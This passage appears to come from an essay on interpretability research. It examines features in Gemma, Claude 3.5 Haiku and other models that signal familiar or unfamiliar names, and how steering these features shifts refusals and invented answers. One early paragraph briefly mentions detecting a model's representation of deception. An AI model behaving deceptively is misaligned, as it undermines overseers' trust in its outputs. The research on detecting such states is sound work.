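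This defence of dictionaries as tools is good, but it limits what an unusual activation can show. If researchers chose the coordinates, a latent that doesn't fit its label may have failed only by their standard. To show that the network made a mistake, they need evidence about the network's own activations, as Chanin and colleagues had when they traced the first letter of "short" to latent 1085.

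Smith also distinguishes between finding evidence that a model represents a concept and showing that it doesn't. A latent is evidence that the model represents deception if it responds to deception and changes the model's behaviour when researchers intervene on it. But if no latent in the dictionary is labelled "deception", the model may still represent deception in a direction the dictionary missed, or behave deceptively without explicitly representing deception.

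## Features that signal a familiar name when the facts are missing

A language model asked about a basketball player who doesn't exist may decline to answer or invent a birthplace. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for the internal states behind this difference. In Gemma 2 2B, they found one latent that activates on familiar names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another that activates on unfamiliar ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

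To find them, the team gave the model unfinished sentences like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. For each latent they then calculated

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

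and chose the latent whose lowest score across players, films, cities and songs was highest. For the unknown-entity latent they reversed the subtraction. As a check, they tried 283 songs released after the model's training data ended. The unknown-entity latent activated on 53% of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6%. The latents also don't just measure how predictable the words of a name are, since their correlation with predictability was below 0.07.

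When Gemma recalls a fact about a name, early attention heads, which move information between tokens (words or parts of words), gather the name at its last token. Later heads extract attributes from there, such as a player's team, and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity latent, these later heads attended less even to a known name. Strengthening the known-entity latent had the opposite effect.

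The team then steered the chat version of the model by adding a latent's direction to its activations, scaled to about twice their usual size. With the unknown-entity latent, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as one about a famous basketball player. With the known-entity latent, it invented facts about "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-entity latent also increased refusals, but the known-entity latent didn't reduce them.

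### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Researchers at Anthropic worked out more of the mechanism in 2025 by studying features of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features came from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what a layer computes rather than its activations. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model generated an apology for not finding a record of him. When they gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it generated "pickleball".

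The difference seems to come from the model refusing by default. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features in every conversation. When a name appears, "unfamiliar name" features, which are also active unless something suppresses them, strengthen that group. For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model outputs "basketball".

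Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the known-answer features when the question was about Michael Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them when it was about Michael Jordan sometimes produced words like "hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' ordinary activations.

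### Steering and ordinary activations

These effects required such strong interventions that the features may not produce them at their usual strength. Che and Li tested this with the two Gemma latents in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (October 2026). Steering worked again, raising the share of questions about unknown entities that the model declined from 33% to 79%. They then changed the unknown-entity latent only at the last token of the name. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance, when they set the latent near the top of its normal range, and by 12 points when they set it to the far higher value that steering reaches.

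They also exchanged values between 148 pairs of questions, each with one known and one unknown entity. The model declined 41 more questions about unknown entities than about known ones. Installing the unknown entity's value in the run on the known entity added a net 5 refusals, 12% of that difference. Removal puts the known entity's value into the run on the unknown entity. Che and Li repeated the exchanges without a dictionary, using the direction between the average activations for known and unknown names.

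| What they exchanged | Share of the difference installed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Direction between averages, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Direction between averages, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four results for the latents was clearly different from zero. The same method gave about 0.95 both ways for a set of 147 grammatical-number features in another model, so it can detect a strong effect. The Gemma direction did better than either latent, which suggests the dictionary captured only part of what the model uses. In Llama, installing the value was nearly enough to cause refusals, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

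Newer models show a similar pattern, although the evidence comes from steering. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, could read familiarity from the activations of twelve models, including Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Only Gemma-4-12B regularly declined to answer. Steering it along a familiarity direction at one layer raised its refusal rate from 24% to 100% for well-known names, and steering the opposite way lowered the rate from 73% to 0% for unknown ones. Without steering, the few famous athletes it declined to discuss tended to have low familiarity scores. Among unfamiliar names, however, the score hardly predicted which ones it would decline, while activations in later layers predicted this well. Familiarity therefore seems to influence the decision to refuse without being the same internal state as that decision.

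### When the name is familiar and the fact is missing

The Anthropic team also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the team strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. For a less famous researcher, none of the known-answer features was active, and the model said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

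Karpathy's name activated the model's familiar-name features, which suppressed the refusal, and the model then named a plausible paper from his field. This explanation fits the results of the interventions, but it is based on one example.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, shows how far familiarity and knowledge can come apart. A probe distinguished 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones almost perfectly in four Polish models, with scores of at least 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Brzezinka then sampled five answers about each famous athlete and counted the athletes for whom all five were correct:

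| Model size (weights) | Strict marking | Lenient marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smaller models often identified an athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Larger models made fewer of these mistakes, although even the smallest model's activations separated famous names from invented ones. The models declined to answer in only two of 2,520 responses about famous, obscure and invented athletes.

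### A familiar name or an available answer

The features active for Karpathy could represent that his name is familiar, that the model can recall something about him, or that it can answer the question. His name was familiar, and the model's choice of a famous deep-learning paper suggests it had information about his field. The features were therefore mistaken only if they represent that the model can answer the question.

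The evidence suggests that familiarity triggers such features. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", Gemma's latent activates at the end of the title, before the model has processed "directed by", so its activation must be the same whether or not the model has stored the fact needed to complete the sentence. In a question such as "Who directed 12 Angry Men?", the request comes before the title and could affect the latent, but the team found the latent using sentences in which the request came after the title.

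In the Polish-adapted models, Brzezinka found that familiarity scores rose with the number of views of an entity's Polish Wikipedia page. Further training on Polish text raised this correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model. This is what we would expect if the score reflects how often a name appeared in the training data. But more Polish text also contains more facts about Polish people, so the increase could also reflect facts the model learned. In the two models tested, the score helped to predict wrong answers even after Brzezinka controlled for page views.

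Che and Li came close to separating familiarity with a name from knowledge of the facts by asking a model about the same thing under different names, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". The common names activated the known-entity latent more, but the model also answered 11.2 percentage points more accurately when the question used the common name. The latent could therefore represent either the name's familiarity or whether the model can answer when the question uses that name. Copying the latent's value from the common name to the rare one recovered none of the lost accuracy, while copying the whole activation at that token recovered nearly all of it.

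The features' effects on later computation favour the other reading. Suppressing the "can't answer" features helps only if an answer is available; otherwise the model invents one. Neander and Millikan disagree in the same way about the frog's prey detector, since Neander goes by what the producer responds to and Millikan by what the consumer needs. By Millikan's standard, the known-answer features misrepresented in the Karpathy case, because they signalled an available answer when there was none. Tuning may also have given the features this content. Gemma's latents came from a dictionary trained on the base model, which engineers had not yet tuned to decline questions, and Ferrando and colleagues suggest that tuning put an existing signal to a new use.

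But several parts of a model can use the same feature. In Gemma, the same latents also affect the heads that extract attributes from a name. For that use, the latents should be active when there is something to extract, as there is for a famous researcher. If Claude's features have a similar second use, their activation for Karpathy was correct for extracting attributes but a mistake for controlling refusal. Models that hardly ever decline, such as Brzezinka's four, may have no refusal for familiarity to control, so the argument from use gives no reason to read the signal as "an answer is available".

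It is also possible that the features correctly represented a familiar name, and the mistake was in how the "can't answer" features responded, as if familiarity guaranteed an answer. Harding's correction test can't rule this out, because it requires first deciding what the features represent. Suppressing them for Karpathy improved the output, but that change corrected a false state if the features represent an available answer and made a true state false if they represent familiarity.

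A better experiment would keep the name and change the question. Researchers could ask Claude what field Karpathy works in, which it can presumably answer, and then ask it to name one of his papers. If the known-answer features were equally active for both questions, that would suggest that they respond to the name and that the mistake lies in how later features use them. If they were less active for the question about papers, but still active enough to prevent a refusal, that would suggest that they respond to whether an answer is available and were too active. They were less active for Karpathy than for Jordan, which fits the second result, but those two prompts also differ in the name.

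Even when no name is familiar, whether a model refuses depends on the question, so some part of the model must take the question into account. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on 15 kinds of question about made-up subjects, so the right response was always to decline. The models invented more answers when a single linear formula could roughly convert the representation of any subject into the representation of its answer, with a correlation between 0.58 and 0.84. Such a formula gives a plausible answer for any name, whereas other kinds of question require a stored fact about the particular subject.

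### Signals that are too weak

Claude's mistake about Karpathy came from features that were active when they should have been inactive or nearly inactive. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (August 2026), Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi described the opposite fault in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. They used short stories, such as one in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. When asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say that it "might" be, but it expressed certainty in 14% of such stories.

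The team looked for transcoder features that were more active when a story left the answer open and that also pushed the model towards "might" or "could". Suppressing the top 20 of these features reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the top 20 features for certainty changed nothing. They conclude that this model sounds certain by default unless a small group of features activates strongly enough to override that. In Claude, by contrast, refusal was the default and the known-answer features had to override it.

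To test the explanation, they multiplied the 20 features' activations in 34 stories where the model had wrongly expressed certainty. At 1.5 times the normal level, 23 answers became correct, and at 2.5 times, 32 did. This shows that more activation would have been enough, but not that the features were at fault. Suppose the model says "might" when these features contribute more than its other parts contribute to "is":

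| Possible fault | Push towards "might" | Push towards "is" | Push towards "might" at 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features are too weak | 7 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The opposing push is too strong | 12 | 15 | 18 |

If 12 against 10 is normal, the features underrepresent the uncertainty in the first row. In the second row, they are as active as they should be, but something else outweighs them. Boosting the features fixes both errors, so it doesn't distinguish between them. To do that, researchers could compare the features' activations in these stories with those in similar stories the model got right, then copy the values from the correct stories into these instead of multiplying the activations.

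A weak activation can be a misrepresentation, much as an inactive plural latent can lead later layers to treat "keys" as singular. But what counts as too weak depends on the consumer. When Mazzaccara and colleagues let the model answer "I don't know", tripling the same features' activations corrected 30 of 82 errors. When they asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5, tripling them corrected only 1 of 241, because the model gave the score 5 a probability of about 95%. The features may carry the right information in all three formats yet barely affect the confidence score. The study covered only one model, which answered without writing out its reasoning first.

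### Correct states that the output doesn't reflect

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) generalise this point in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. They argue that a language model runs many mechanisms of uneven quality in parallel, so a wrong output doesn't show that the model lacks a sound mechanism. The sound mechanism may stay inactive, receive the wrong input, be outweighed by other mechanisms or need more computation than a single pass allows.

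In one example, researchers found parts of a model that correctly judge whether an argument is logically valid. Other parts respond to whether its statements are plausible, and they can outweigh the correct judgement when a valid argument has absurd premises. In another example, models failed at balancing parentheses because unreliable mechanisms overpowered reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. The Manhattan taxi network has an accurate map, but it can lose track of the taxi on trips much harder than those in its training because it writes the taxi's position too weakly.

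Invented answers may sometimes have a similar cause. In Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a latent that was active just before the answer, after the model had processed the whole question. It responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information, and it tended to be more active before wrong answers than before correct ones. In a pair of one wrong and one correct answer, the latent would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. The team excluded questions that the model declined to answer. The latent may be a partly accurate sign of missing knowledge that had too little effect on the output to make the model decline. It could instead be responding to something that merely makes a question hard.

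The Karpathy case fits less clearly. Suppressing the known-answer features let the "can't answer" features recover, and the model then rightly declined to answer. But the "can't answer" features are active by default, whether or not the model has the fact, so their recovery doesn't show that the model had detected a missing fact. An unused signal about missing facts would have to differ between questions the model can and can't answer, even about the same person. Strengthening that signal within its normal range should then stop the invented answers without changing the correct ones. Steering Gemma with the unknown-entity latent fails this test, since it also made the model decline to answer about a famous player.
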